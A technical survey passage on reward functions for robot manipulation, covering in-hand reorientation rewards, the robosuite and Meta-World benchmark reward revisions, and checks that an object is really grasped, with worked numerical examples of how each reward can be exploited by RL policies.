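| Allegro | 4 | 94.8 | 68.0 |

The four-fingered hand followed the object's path at least as well as the others, but its contact score was about 12 points lower. The lower score may not matter if the task is only to move the object, and forcing a robot to copy human contacts could rule out grips that suit its hand better. Contacts matter more when they are part of the task, as when one hand has to steady a bottle while the other opens it.

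## Rewards for turning a held object to a target orientation, from 2018

In-hand reorientation is the task of turning a held object with the fingers until it matches a target orientation. To turn a block over in one hand, for example, the fingers have to let go, move and grip it again, usually several times. Robots need this skill to use tools, and *DexReMoE* (2025) gives the example of a screwdriver, which only works once it lines up with the screw. The Adroit pen task was an early simulated version. The reward can depend almost entirely on the angle between the object's current and target orientations.

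### The angle between two orientations

A single rotation about some axis can bring an object from any orientation to the target orientation. The size of that rotation is the angle θ between the two orientations.

Simulators usually store an orientation as a quaternion, which consists of four numbers (w, x, y, z). For a rotation by θ about an axis n of length 1,

w = cos(θ/2) and (x, y, z) = sin(θ/2) · n.

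To find the rotation between object and target, the program reverses the signs of x, y and z in the target's quaternion and multiplies the object's quaternion by the result. In the product, the last three numbers form a vector of length sin(θ/2), so

θ = 2 · arcsin(min(1, √(x² + y² + z²))).

The minimum guards against rounding errors that push the length slightly above 1. (The paper *Isaac Gym* (2021), on NVIDIA's simulator, prints a maximum here in its Shadow hand formula, but the code limits the value to 1.)

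Suppose the target is the block's original orientation, (1, 0, 0, 0), and the block has turned 90° about a horizontal axis and then 90° about the vertical one. Multiplying (0.707, 0, 0, 0.707) by (0.707, 0.707, 0, 0) gives its current orientation, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The last three numbers form a vector of length 0.866, which is the sine of 60°, so θ is 2 × 60° = 120°. This is less than the 180° the block turned in total because a single 120° turn about a diagonal axis undoes both quarter turns.

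An attempt succeeds when θ falls below a tolerance, often 0.4 radians (23°) or 0.1 radians (6°). The chance that a completely random orientation lies within θ of the target is (θ − sin θ)/π, which is about 1 in 300 for the looser tolerance and 1 in 19,000 for the tighter one. The tolerance therefore greatly affects how often an untrained hand succeeds by luck.

### OpenAI's reward for progress

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a policy for the five-fingered Shadow hand entirely in simulation. The block starts on the palm. As soon as it comes within 0.4 radians of the target, a new target appears. The episode ends after 50 successes, a drop, or eight seconds without reaching the current target. The reward for each step is

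r = θₜ − θₜ₊₁ + 5 · 1[target reached] − 20 · 1[object dropped],

where θₜ and θₜ₊₁ are the angles before and after the step, in radians.

For a target 90° away, the hand earns about 1.2 for turning the block to the edge of the tolerance and another 5 for reaching the target. The penalty for a drop is about as large as the reward for three such successes. If every attempt ended in either a success or a drop, the policy would have to succeed more than 76% of the time to earn more than it would by holding still. The progress term helps before the policy is that good, because it rewards small, safe turns.

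The progress term, like the reduction in distance described in the first section, gives no net reward for moving back and forth. The table compares it with a one-sided version that does not penalize turning back.

| Change in remaining angle | Two-sided reward | One-sided reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60° to 40° | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| 40° to 60° | −0.35 | 0 |
| 60° to 40° | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| 40° to 60° | −0.35 | 0 |
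| Total | 0 | +0.70 |

Discounting changes the two-sided total only slightly. With a discount of 0.998 per step, rocking forward and back by 20° earns less than 0.001.

Under the one-sided version, rocking the block could earn more than reaching a target. Each step lasts 80 milliseconds, so the eight-second limit allows 100 steps. Rocking the block by 10° per step for all 100 steps would earn about 8.7, compared with 6.2 for reaching a target 90° away. A skilled hand could reach several targets in eight seconds, but an unskilled one would probably learn to rock the block first.

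### Results on the real hand

The OpenAI team counted how many targets in a row the hand reached before it dropped the object, ran out of time or reached the limit of 50. They ran ten trials per policy on the physical robot.

| Object and how the system tracked it | Mean in simulation | Mean on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, motion capture | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
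| Block, motion capture, one wrist joint locked | 44.2 | 26.4 | 28.5 |
| Block, cameras | 30.0 | 15.2 | 11.5 |
| Octagonal prism, motion capture | 29.0 | 7.8 | 5 |

Individual trials in the first row ranged from 1 success to 50, so the averages are rough. The most common failure was dropping the object while the wrist tilted downwards, which is probably why locking the wrist helped. In a brief attempt with a sphere, the robot never managed more than a few consecutive rotations.

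The policy learned without demonstrations, and the reward had no terms for the fingers. The hand still developed several grips that people use, such as a fingertip pinch and a three-finger grip. It tended to use its little finger for precise grips, perhaps because that finger has an extra joint on this hand. A reward that covers only the object can therefore produce natural motion. The team randomly varied friction, masses and other physical properties during training, which may have ruled out some of the tricks that work only in one simulator setting.

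*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* reports ablations that kept the reward the same but removed either these random variations or the policy's memory of earlier steps. The real hand averaged 18.8 successes with both, 1.1 without any random variation, and 4.7 without memory. How well the reward worked therefore depended heavily on the rest of the training. The ablations do not show whether the bonus of 5 or the penalty of 20 was a good choice.

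### The same reward for a Rubik's cube

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) kept the reward's structure and constants, but the progress term measured the distance between the cube's whole state and the target state. Existing software worked out which moves would solve the puzzle, and the policy had to carry them out one at a time. Each target required either a flip, which brings another face to the top, or a 90° turn of the top face.

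The largest change was automatic domain randomisation, which widens the range of simulated conditions as the policy improves. Akkaya and colleagues first tested it on the block. After about two weeks of training, a policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7 successes on the real hand, while one with automatically widened ranges averaged 13.3. Their best policy, after months of training, averaged 32.0.

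Solving a fully scrambled Rubik's cube required 43 successful flips and turns. The best policy averaged 26.8 and reached 43 in two of ten trials when sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When cameras estimated those angles too, the average fell to 12.8 and no trial reached 43.

The team also reran the 2018 block policy, which averaged 4.0 successes instead of 18.8, presumably because the hardware and simulation had changed. Small differences between results from different years are therefore weak evidence about the reward, even when the robot is nominally the same.

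### Isaac Gym's reward for closeness

The Shadow and Allegro hand tasks in *Isaac Gym* use a different reward:

r = 1/(θ + 0.1) − 10 · d − 0.0002 · ‖a‖² + 250 · 1[target reached].

Here d is the distance in metres between the object and its intended place in the hand, and a is the action. The code has a penalty for dropping the object but sets it to zero, so dropping the object loses only the reward that the hand could have earned afterwards.

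The first term rewards the block's orientation at every step, even when the block does not move. The table leaves out the bonuses and the other terms.

| Remaining angle | OpenAI: standing still | OpenAI: turning 1° closer | Isaac Gym: standing still, per step | Isaac Gym: increase per step after turning 1° closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0.017 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 30° | 0 | 0.017 | 1.60 | 0.046 |
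| 5° | 0 | 0.017 | 5.34 | 0.55 |

OpenAI's reward gives 0.017 once for each degree gained. Under Isaac Gym's reward, the increase applies again at every step for as long as the block stays in its new orientation. The last degrees are also worth far more than the first, which encourages precision. (At 5°, the block is already inside both common tolerances, so the hand would also have received the success bonus.)

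The second reward can therefore give a lot for holding the block still near the target. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 radians and the hand holds the block 6° (0.105 radians) from the target, just outside the tolerance. The reward is then about 4.9 per step, which adds up to the success bonus in 51 steps, or 2.6 seconds at the Allegro task's 20 steps per second.

Reaching the target brings the bonus at once, but then a new target appears. If that target is 120° away and the hand turns the block at a steady speed, it earns an average of about 1.2 per step on the way. Without discounting or a time limit, continuing to reach targets earns more than waiting just outside the tolerance only if each target takes fewer than about 68 steps, or 3.4 seconds. With a tolerance of 0.4 radians, the hand has to wait further away, where it earns about 2 per step, so the limit rises to about 11 seconds.

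The trained Shadow hand reached dozens of targets in a row in simulation, so this incentive did not prevent it from learning the task. The incentive could matter more for slower hands or harder objects. OpenAI's reward gives nothing for waiting at any angle, although the drop penalty can still lead a poor policy to move less.

*Isaac Gym* reports 20 successes in a row after less than an hour of training on one graphics processor, compared with 30 hours on OpenAI's computing cluster. The simulator, action format and network also differed, so this comparison does not show that the inverse-angle reward is better.

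The paper's TriFinger task, in which three robot fingers move a cube to a target position and orientation, uses a sharper version, 1/(3θ + 0.01). This rises from 3.7 at 5° to 16 at 1° and 100 at zero. Another term guides the fingertips towards the cube, but only for the first 50 million steps of training, after which the policy no longer needs a reward for finding the object. On the real robot, the policy's mean success rate was 55%.

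MotrixLab's *Shadow Hand Cube Repose* still uses the original kernel, with the same weight of 1 and constant of 0.1, according to its documentation.

### Many shapes and a downward-facing hand

*A System for General In-Hand Object Re-Orientation* (2021) extended the task from a block to thousands of object shapes in simulation. The same angle-based reward formula applies to every shape because θ depends only on orientation. With symmetric objects, however, a policy that relies on cameras may receive different rewards for states it cannot tell apart. For example, an unmarked cube looks the same after a quarter turn, but θ has changed by 90°.

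In *Visual Dexterity*, Chen, Tippur and colleagues (2022) extended the task to real objects with new and complex shapes. Their controller uses a single depth camera, which measures the distance to each visible point. It can turn objects by any angle in a median time of about seven seconds. They also tested it with the palm facing down, which they describe as the most challenging case.

When the palm faces up, the object can often rest on it while a finger moves, but when the palm faces down, the other fingers have to support the object's whole weight. Under a reward for progress toward the target orientation, the only benefit of holding on is avoiding the drop penalty. A reward for closeness to the target encourages an untrained hand to keep hold of the object before it can turn it, but also encourages it to hold the object without turning it. Designers can reduce that conflict by changing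 how training starts, as a 2026 system described below does.

### Tolerance and hold time in DeXtreme

In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) used Isaac Gym's reward to train a policy for a real Allegro hand with a fixed wrist. They kept the inverse-angle term, the position penalty and the bonus of 250, and added penalties for fast joints and sudden changes in the commanded joint positions. Cameras tracked a 6.5 cm cube with letters on its faces. The targets could have any orientation, whereas OpenAI's block targets always had one face pointing straight up.

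Training used a tolerance of 0.1 radians (about 6°), and testing used 0.4 (about 23°). The policy thus learned to turn the cube to within 6° of the target, which left a margin of 17° in testing for errors in the camera-based estimate of the cube's orientation. Those errors averaged about 5° in tests on simulated images.

In the Isaac Gym experiments, policies with memory reached 37 successes in a row after just under six hours of training with either tolerance. A policy trained at the tighter tolerance of 0.1 and tested at 0.4 reached up to 44. These results are from simulation, where the policy does not have to rely on a camera estimate.

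A cube can spin through the target orientation more easily than it can stop there, and a single wrong camera estimate can look like a success. Handa and colleagues therefore also required the cube to stay within 0.4 radians of the target for 10 consecutive frames, about a third of a second at the policy's control rate. They ran ten trials of every condition on each of three days.

| How the simulator varied conditions | Required hold | Mean successes on each day | Median on each day |
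|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ranges | None | 27.8, 26.6, 20.8 | 14, 20.5, 12 |
| Automatic ranges | 10 frames | 21.0, 20.1, 16.6 | 16.5, 15.5, 11.5 |
| Hand-chosen ranges | None | 14.8, 11.9, 10.0 | 14.5, 9.5, 9.5 |

The hold requirement lowered the mean success counts by about a quarter, but the medians changed little. Much of the difference in means comes from a few exceptionally long runs, including one of 112 successes. In simulation, the mean fell from 38.4 without a hold to 33.3 with a 10-frame hold and 27.3 with a 20-frame hold.

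The policy was not trained to hold the cube still. A new target appeared as soon as the cube reached the old one, so the reward did not encourage slowing down. Handa and colleagues note that making the cube stop completely would require a different reward.

The policies trained with hand-chosen ranges sometimes got stuck with the cube in one position. The inverse-angle term rewards a stuck cube too, but automatic ranges fixed this without changing the reward, so the reward was not the only cause. Policies trained from different random starting networks also performed quite differently on the real hand despite similar results in simulation. Handa and colleagues suspect that many different behaviours score equally well in the simulator, just as many finger motions can produce the same object motion.

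### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Some newer reward functions directly reward staying at the target. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses*, discussed in the first section, rewards every step inside the target region as well as completion. *Cyclops Reorient*, an unreviewed training log, gives its hold term a weight of 11.4 and its orientation term a weight of 30. Success requires five steps within 0.2 radians of the target, and the next target appears only after a delay of 20 steps, which gives the policy time to practise staying still.

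*PTLD* (2026), which trains a hand to work by touch, keeps the rotation term and success bonus and adds a bonus for reaching several targets in a row. Other terms encourage fingertip contact, keeping the object centred, and natural finger movements. Each episode starts from a stable grasp, so the policy does not have to learn to pick the object up. On the real hand, the policy receives no measurement of the object's orientation. The team used a marker on the object only to check whether it had reached the target.

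*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) requires training to improve on what a policy guided by the dense reward alone would achieve at the task. Its code for Bi-DexHands, a two-handed benchmark, returns the usual dense reward, which combines position, angle, action and bonus terms, and a separate value that records only whether the object reached its target. The method measures improvement with the second value, so a hand that collected dense reward by waiting near the target would not count as an improvement. The benchmark's dense reward also discourages waiting by applying half the drop penalty when time runs out.

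*ADEPT* (2026) replaces the angle with the average distance e between the eight corners of an imaginary cube in its current and target poses. The cube is 30 cm wide and moves with the object. The reward is

r = exp(−10 · h) + 5 · g · exp(−α · e) + 0.01 · g,

where h is the distance from the object to the farthest part of the hand. The gate g is 1 only while the thumb and at least one other finger each press with more than 1 newton. An object that lies in the right orientation without this grip earns nothing from the second term.

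Measuring distances between corners puts position and rotation errors in the same unit, and making the imaginary cube larger gives rotation more weight. With a 30 cm cube, a position error of 1 cm has the same effect as a rotation error of about 2.7° around an axis through the centres of two opposite faces.

During training, α rises from 15 to 30. The table shows the second term for a rotation around the same axis, with the object in the right place and the gate open.

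| Remaining angle | α = 15 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| 30° | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| 5° | 3.79 | 2.87 |

The lower value guides the policy from far away, and the higher one favours accuracy once the policy can already turn the object.

*ADEPT* also begins training without gravity and with objects at half their final size. Gravity and object size increase in 50 stages, and training moves to the next stage when the success rate exceeds 40%. The hand can therefore practise turning an object before it has to grip firmly enough not to drop it.

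## Rewards in the robosuite and Meta-World benchmarks and their revisions, 2018–2025

Most teams in the previous sections wrote a reward for their own task, so a difference between two results could come from either the reward or the algorithm. A benchmark should remove that ambiguity by fixing the robot, simulator, tasks, reward and success condition, so that only the algorithm varies.

When a benchmark score is an average return, changing the reward changes the score, even for a policy that behaves exactly as before. When the score is a success rate, the reward affects it only through what the policy learns during training. Researchers often compare a new algorithm with results from older papers, and the comparison is valid only if all the algorithms were trained on the same reward.

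### Lifting a cube in robosuite

The simulation software robosuite grew out of SURREAL, a project on reinforcement learning for robot arms that published its own benchmark in 2018. In *robosuite*, Zhu, Wong and colleagues (2020) presented version 1.0, which has nine standard tasks for one or two simulated arms. Every task uses a sparse reward by default, and most also have a dense one that the user can switch on.

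For Lift, in which an arm has to raise a cube from a table, robosuite's documentation lists these dense rewards per step:

- up to 1 for bringing the gripper to the cube
- 0.25 for grasping it
- 1 for lifting it.

The three terms add up to 2.25, which is also the sparse reward for a lifted cube. The software then divides the reward by 2.25, so the maximum is 1 per step.

A policy that grips the cube firmly but never lifts it receives (1 + 0.25)/2.25 ≈ 0.56 per step. Its return would be about 278 out of 500 over the 500-step episodes that Zhu and colleagues used. A policy that only holds its open gripper at the cube would have a return of about 222. Closing the fingers therefore adds 56 to the return, and lifting the cube adds another 222.

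Lifting always earns more than gripping here, and the episode runs to its full length after success, so the reward does not encourage stalling. However, the lifting reward is all or nothing. A policy gains nothing by raising the cube partway and has to reach the required height by chance, though this is a short movement once the gripper holds the cube.

An average return of 278 could also come from a policy that lifts the cube at once in 56% of episodes and earns nothing in the rest. That policy needs to become more reliable, whereas one that earns 278 by completing only the earlier stages needs to learn the last stage. Readers cannot distinguish the two from a learning curve that shows only returns.

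### Picking, placing, stacking and opening doors

In PickPlace, the arm moves four objects from a bin into their containers. In NutAssembly, it fits two nuts over two pegs. Both tasks use the same reward stages and have easier versions with a single object.

| Stage | Reward per step | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0 to 0.1 | None |
| Grasp | 0.35 | The gripper holds an object |
| Lift | 0.35 to 0.5, rising with height | The gripper holds the object |
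| Hover | 0.5 to 0.7, rising as the object nears its container or peg | The object is off the table |
| Solved | 1.0 per object | The object is in its container or on its peg |

Until the task is solved, robosuite gives only the largest of the first four rewards. The ranges for grasping, lifting and hovering follow one another without gaps or overlap, so a policy never loses reward by moving to the next stage. The lifting reward also requires a grasp, which the simulator checks separately, whereas the Lego reward of Popov and colleagues tested only height.

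Stack, in which the arm puts one cube on another, uses a mixture of sums and maxima. The reward is the largest of these three:

- reaching (up to 0.25) plus grasping (0.25)
- lifting (1) plus aligning the two cubes (up to 0.5)
- stacking (2).

The Door task gives a reward of up to 0.25 for reaching the handle and, if the door has a latch, up to 0.25 more for turning the handle. The reward is 1 when the door is open. In a two-arm task where one arm passes a hammer to the other, the reward rises to 1.5 while both arms hold the hammer and to 2 when only the second arm holds it.

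The table compares the tasks after robosuite scales each maximum to 1.

| Task | Most a policy can earn per step by reaching | Most it can earn without finishing | Return from the latter over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.44 | 0.56 | 278 |
| Door with a latch | 0.25 | 0.50 | 250 |
| PickPlace or NutAssembly, one object | 0.10 | 0.70 | 350 |
| Stack | 0.125 | 0.75 | 375 |
| Two-arm handover | 0.125 | 0.75 | 375 |

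A high reward just before the end helps a policy get that far, but it also makes the last move riskier. Suppose an arm holds a cube directly above its place in the Stack task. If it tries to stack the cube and fails, the cube falls to the table, and the arm earns at most 0.125 per step for staying near it. If the arm cannot pick the cube up again, trying to stack it earns more than holding on only if

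p + 0.125 · (1 − p) > 0.75,

where p is the chance of success. The arm has to succeed more than 71% of the time. The same calculation gives 67% for PickPlace with one object, and 43% for the composite reward of Popov and colleagues, in which carrying a brick earned at most half as much as stacking it. An arm that can recover from a drop can afford more failures.

The full PickPlace task divides the reward by four because there are four objects. An arm that holds one object over its container for the whole episode has a return of at most 88 out of 500.

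Zhu and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that encourages varied actions, on all nine tasks with five random seeds each. SAC solved lifting, door opening and a task in which two arms fit a peg into a hole. It made slow progress on the other six, which they attributed to the exploration that longer tasks require. Stalling just before the end of a task could also explain the slow progress, but their curves show average returns, so readers cannot tell where the policies stopped.

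Zhu and colleagues also compared two ways of controlling the arm, using the same reward for both. On lifting and door opening, policies learned faster when their actions specified gripper movements than when they specified joint speeds. The team therefore recommends using the Panda arm with gripper-movement control for fair comparisons.

A robosuite task's name does not fully specify its reward either. Users can turn off normalisation, which multiplies every Lift return by 2.25. The default episode has 1,000 steps, twice as many as in the published curves. A faster physics mode is also on by default, and users have to turn it off to stay compatible with data recorded in version 1.4.1 or earlier.

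### Meta-World's first reward

In *Meta-World*, Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) took on the harder problem of writing rewards for 50 tasks that a single policy could learn together. A simulated Sawyer arm performs tasks such as opening drawers, pressing buttons, hammering, and putting a nut on a peg. In the multi-task tests, MT10 and MT50, one policy trains on ten or all 50 tasks and is scored by its average success rate.

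The rewards had to make every task learnable by itself. They also had to have similar structures and sizes, because a learner that trains on several tasks at once tends to favour the ones with large rewards. For picking up an object and placing it, the paper gives

r = −‖h − o‖ + 1[‖h − o‖ < 0.05] · 100 · min(o_z, z_target) + 1[|o_z − z_target| < 0.05] · 1000 · exp(−‖o − g‖²/0.01),

where h, o and g are the positions of the gripper, the object and the goal, o_z is the object's height, and z_target is the height to which the arm should lift it. (The printed version lacks the minus sign in the exponent. Without it, the reward would grow as the object moved away from the goal.)

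The table gives some values for a lifting height of 20 cm. Heights are measured from the tabletop, and the gripper is at the object in every row but the first.

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Gripper 20 cm from the object, which lies on the table | −0.2 |
| Object 10 cm up | 10 |
| Object 20 cm up and 20 cm from the goal | 38 |
| Object 20 cm up and 8 cm from the goal | 547 |
| Object at the goal, 20 cm up | 1,020 |

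Nearly all of the reward comes from the last 20 cm. An attempt succeeds if the object is within 7 cm of the goal, so the fourth row is a failure even though its reward is more than half the maximum.

The formula leaves out part of what the reward did. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, describe the original reward as a script for one task, in which the arm carries an object past a wall:

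1. Move the gripper above the object and open it.
2. Once it is directly above the object, move it down.
3. Close it when it is close enough to the object, and remember that this has happened.
4. Raise it to a height that clears any wall.
5. Move it above the goal.
6. Lower it to the goal.

The designers adapted this script to other tasks by removing the steps each task did not need. For reaching, they kept only the part that guides the gripper to its goal. Three members of the *Meta-World+* team also worked on the 2019 paper, so they were in a good position to know how the reward worked. *Meta-World+* plots a pick-and-place reward that reaches about 1,200 per step, more than the printed formula gives for any realistic lifting height.

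The script's memory causes a problem for the learner because the policy's observations contain only the positions of the gripper and objects at the current and previous steps, not whether the gripper closed earlier in the episode. An empty gripper next to the object may be about to grasp it for the first time, or may have grasped and dropped it several steps ago. These two situations can produce the same observation even though the script is at a different step in each and gives different rewards. The critic can then at best predict an average of the two returns.

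In 2019, Yu and colleagues trained SAC on each task separately and found that it could learn all 50 "to some degree". McLean and colleagues report that on some tasks, even a policy that optimised these same rewards would never reach a high success rate.

### Four aims for the second reward

The second set contains 50 mostly separate reward functions. McLean and colleagues list four aims and describe how far the designers got with them.

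| Aim | Reported result |
|---|---|
| PPO can learn each task to a high success rate within 20 million steps | About 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks |
| The reward imposes no motion that the success condition does not call for, such as rising to avoid an obstacle | The rewards use important states, such as whether the gripper holds the object, but contain little information about avoiding obstacles |
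| Rewards have similar sizes across tasks | All range from about 0.1 to 10 |
| The reward does not depend on earlier states or hidden variables | The rewards contain no explicit information about the order of events |

The designers found it hard to meet the first three aims at once. More guidance makes a task easier for PPO to learn, but it also specifies how the arm should move. The old script is an extreme case because it prescribes a route from above the object to above the goal. It would not have rewarded pushing the object around the wall, which might also have worked.

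### Fuzzy constraints and the Hamacher product

To build the new rewards, the designers wrote each task as a set of conditions, such as "the gripper is around the object" and "the object is at the goal". They scored each condition with a fuzzy constraint, a number between 0 and 1 that reaches 1 when the condition holds and falls gradually as the state moves away from it.

Where two conditions must both hold, the reward combines their values a and b with the Hamacher product,

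H(a, b) = ab / (a + b − ab).

If b = 1, this simplifies to a/(a + 1 − a) = a, so a condition that already holds has no further effect on the reward. H also never exceeds the smaller of the two values, so a policy cannot make up for failing at one condition by doing very well at the other.

Suppose a measures how well the gripper holds an object and b how close the object is to its goal. At the start, both are 0.1. The arm then grips the object perfectly but leaves it where it is, so a rises to 1 and b stays at 0.1. A plain sum gives 1.1 out of a possible 2, or 55% of the maximum. The Hamacher product gives

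(1 × 0.1) / (1 + 0.1 − 0.1) = 0.1,

or 10% of the maximum. Under the sum, an arm that holds the object without moving it already has more than half the reward. Under the Hamacher product, it still has 90% to gain by carrying the object to the goal.

The table adds the ordinary product for comparison. The sum is halved so that its maximum is also 1.

| Grip, a | Placement, b | Half the sum | Ordinary product | Hamacher product |
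|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two products differ only when neither condition holds, which is most of the time with an untrained policy. In the first row, the Hamacher product is 50 times as large as the ordinary one, so it gives the policy a stronger signal to follow. As with the object reward of Sun and colleagues, though, progress on one condition still adds little reward while the other is low. If a stays at 0.1, raising b from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.019, compared with 0.1 if the grip is perfect.

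When satisfying either of two conditions was enough, the designers combined them in a weighted sum. They could also add a constraint that keeps the gripper out of a small region without affecting the rest of the task, since its value is 1 everywhere else. If PPO failed to learn a task, they added constraints until it succeeded.

Finally, they multiplied the result by 10. McLean and colleagues report that PPO did much better when the maximum reward per step was 10 rather than 1. Multiplying a reward by 10 does not change how policies rank, so this difference must come from how the learning algorithm handles the scale of rewards.

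### The undocumented replacement

The original Meta-World paper used the first reward for its results, and a revised version from 2021 used the second. According to McLean and colleagues, the software's maintainers at some point overwrote the first set of rewards with the second without documenting the change. Researchers who ran Meta-World in different years could therefore train on rewards with a maximum of either about 1,200 or 10 per step without knowing that two versions existed.

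McLean and colleagues reran several multi-task algorithms on both rewards, with ten random seeds each. The table shows results for three of the algorithms on the ten-task test. The published scores come from the 2024 paper by Hendawy and colleagues that introduced MOORE.

| Algorithm | Published success rate | Rerun with the first reward | Rerun with the second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
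| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

Soft Modularization, PaCo and MOORE all change how one network shares its parameters between tasks. The published score for Soft Modularization came from the first reward, while the scores for PaCo and MOORE came from the second, so MOORE appeared to beat Soft Modularization by 17 points. In the reruns, Soft Modularization led MOORE by 10 points on the first reward and by 2 on the second. The 2-point difference may be noise, but MOORE's lead disappeared when both algorithms were trained on the same reward.

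PaCo shows the largest effect, with a success rate almost three times as high under the second reward. Part of this gap may come from tuning, because McLean and colleagues took each algorithm's settings from its original paper, and PaCo's settings suited the second reward. Tuning PaCo for the first reward might have raised its success rate there above 26.2%. The comparison measures the effect of changing only the reward, as the undocumented replacement did.

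*Meta-World+* also reports some scores inconsistently. It gives PaCo's published score as 85.4% in one table and 71.6% in another; the second is much closer to the rerun result. For MOORE on all 50 tasks with the second reward, it reports 65.3% in one place and 72.0% in another. Soft Modularization reached 65.8%, so it is unclear whether the two algorithms roughly tied or MOORE led by about 6 points.

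The second reward raised the scores of these three algorithms more on ten tasks than on 50. Soft Modularization gained 13.5 points on ten tasks and 5.2 on 50, PaCo gained 47.4 and 39.8, and MOORE gained 21.8 and 4.1. These figures conflict with the text's statement that the first reward was an even greater handicap with 50 tasks than with ten.

A fourth algorithm, PCGrad, removes the part of one task's update that would undo another's. Its 2020 paper reported success rates of 90% on ten tasks and 70% on 50, but the rerun on the first reward reached only 70.5% and 45.8%. McLean and colleagues suspect that the original runs used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available.

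### Why the second reward worked better

McLean and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the critic. They argue that when rewards are similar in size across tasks, the critic can predict returns more accurately, and the policy learns better from its predictions. As evidence, they show that a multi-task version of SAC had a much lower critic loss, or prediction error, and a higher success rate with the second reward.

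The mechanism is plausible because one critic has to predict returns for every task, and those returns can differ greatly in size. At a discount of 0.99, a policy that stays in a solved state has an expected return of 120,000 if it earns 1,200 per step, but only 1,000 if it earns 10. If the critic is 10% off on a task with a return of 100,000 and on another with a return of 1,000, the squared errors are 100 million and 10,000. Training reduces the total squared error, so it will mostly improve predictions for the first task and do little for the second.

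The lower loss is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because SAC's critic minimises a squared error. Dividing every reward by 120 would divide the loss by 14,400 even if the predictions were proportionally no more accurate. A fairer comparison would measure the error relative to the size of the returns.

The two sets of rewards differ in size, but the second also gives different guidance and does not depend on the past. Training on the first reward divided by 120 would help to separate these effects because it would change only the size. With PPO, size mattered by itself, but smaller was not always better, since a maximum of 10 worked better than 1.

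### Different results in meta-learning

Meta-World also has tests for meta-learning, in which a policy trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one in a few attempts. ML10 has ten training tasks and ML45 has 45, and both then test the policy on five new tasks. McLean and colleagues tried two standard methods. MAML trains network parameters that need only a few updates to suit a new task. RL² gives the policy a record of its recent observations, actions and rewards, so that it can adapt without parameter updates.

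| Method | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | No significant difference from the second reward | About the same as RL² |
| RL² | Much worse | About the same as MAML |

McLean and colleagues attribute this to how each method uses the reward. Unlike SAC, neither has a critic that learns by small updates. Both compare returns with a linear prediction refitted to each batch of attempts, so large rewards do not disrupt training in the same way. But RL² also feeds the raw rewards into the policy network, and with the first reward function that input can jump from slightly below zero to more than 1,000.

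These results somewhat support the view that reward size was the main problem. If the first reward had simply guided the arm badly, MAML should have performed worse too. But both methods had modest success rates on the new tasks even with the better reward, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

### Keeping both versions

McLean and colleagues included both earlier sets of rewards in their release instead of writing a third, and the user chooses one when creating a task. Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions*, the benchmark's current documentation, lists the setting as `reward_func_version`, with the values `v1` and `v2`. According to the same page, results in older papers used the first reward for tasks with names ending in "-v1" and the second for those ending in "-v2".

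In the new release, task names end in "-v3" whichever reward the user selects, so the name no longer identifies the reward and papers have to state the reward setting too. McLean and colleagues ask researchers to report the software version and to rerun the algorithms they compare against instead of copying published scores.

The second request takes a lot of computing time. One run on 50 tasks took them about 25 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, so ten seeds of a single algorithm on a single reward would take about 250 hours. To shorten early experiments, they added a 25-task version that takes about half as long.

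## Checks that an object is really grasped, from 2020

A robot can earn rewards for height, closeness or contact without grasping the object. It can push a block up a sloping wall, toss it, scoop it up on the backs of its fingers or press on it with one finger. The table shows which simple tests each behaviour passes.

| Behaviour | Block is raised | Gripper is close | Gripper touches it | Both finger pads touch it |
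|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing it up a slope with one finger | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tossing it | Yes | Briefly | Until release | No |
| Scooping it up on the backs of the fingers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pressing it onto the table with one finger | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pinching and lifting it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A check that requires both height and contact rules out tossing or pressing the object, but still accepts pushing or scooping it. The checks designers have used since 2020 differ mainly in how many of these behaviours they rule out.

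### Height before distance to the goal

Isaac Lab's lifting task uses a fairly loose check. It rewards the arm for bringing the cube near its goal only while the cube is above a set height. Without this condition, the arm could get some of that reward by sliding the cube along the table.

Suppose the goal is 20 cm above the table and 30 cm to one side of the cube, and the reward is 1 − tanh(d/0.3), where d is the distance from the cube to the goal in metres. The cube starts 36 cm from the goal, where the reward is 0.17 per step. Sliding it until it is directly below the goal raises the reward to 0.42, even if the gripper never closes. With the gate, the reward is zero at both positions.

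The gate accepts any way of raising the cube, including the push, the toss and the scoop. A badly chosen threshold can even accept a cube that still touches the table. For example, a 5 cm cube standing on one corner has its centre 4.3 cm up, above a 4 cm threshold. MotrixLab also requires the gripper to be near the cube, which limits the reward for a toss but doesn't exclude the push or the scoop.

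### Contact on both finger pads

For a parallel-jaw gripper, robosuite treats an object as grasped if both finger pads touch it. It checks each pad separately for contact between the pad's and the object's geoms, the simple shapes that the simulator uses to compute collisions. Pressing with one finger or scooping with the outside of the fingers fails this test.

The test doesn't measure force, so it counts a cube as grasped even when the pads only brush its sides. It also accepts a cube held at an angle, the kind of grip that later interfered with stacking in the experiments of Popov and colleagues.

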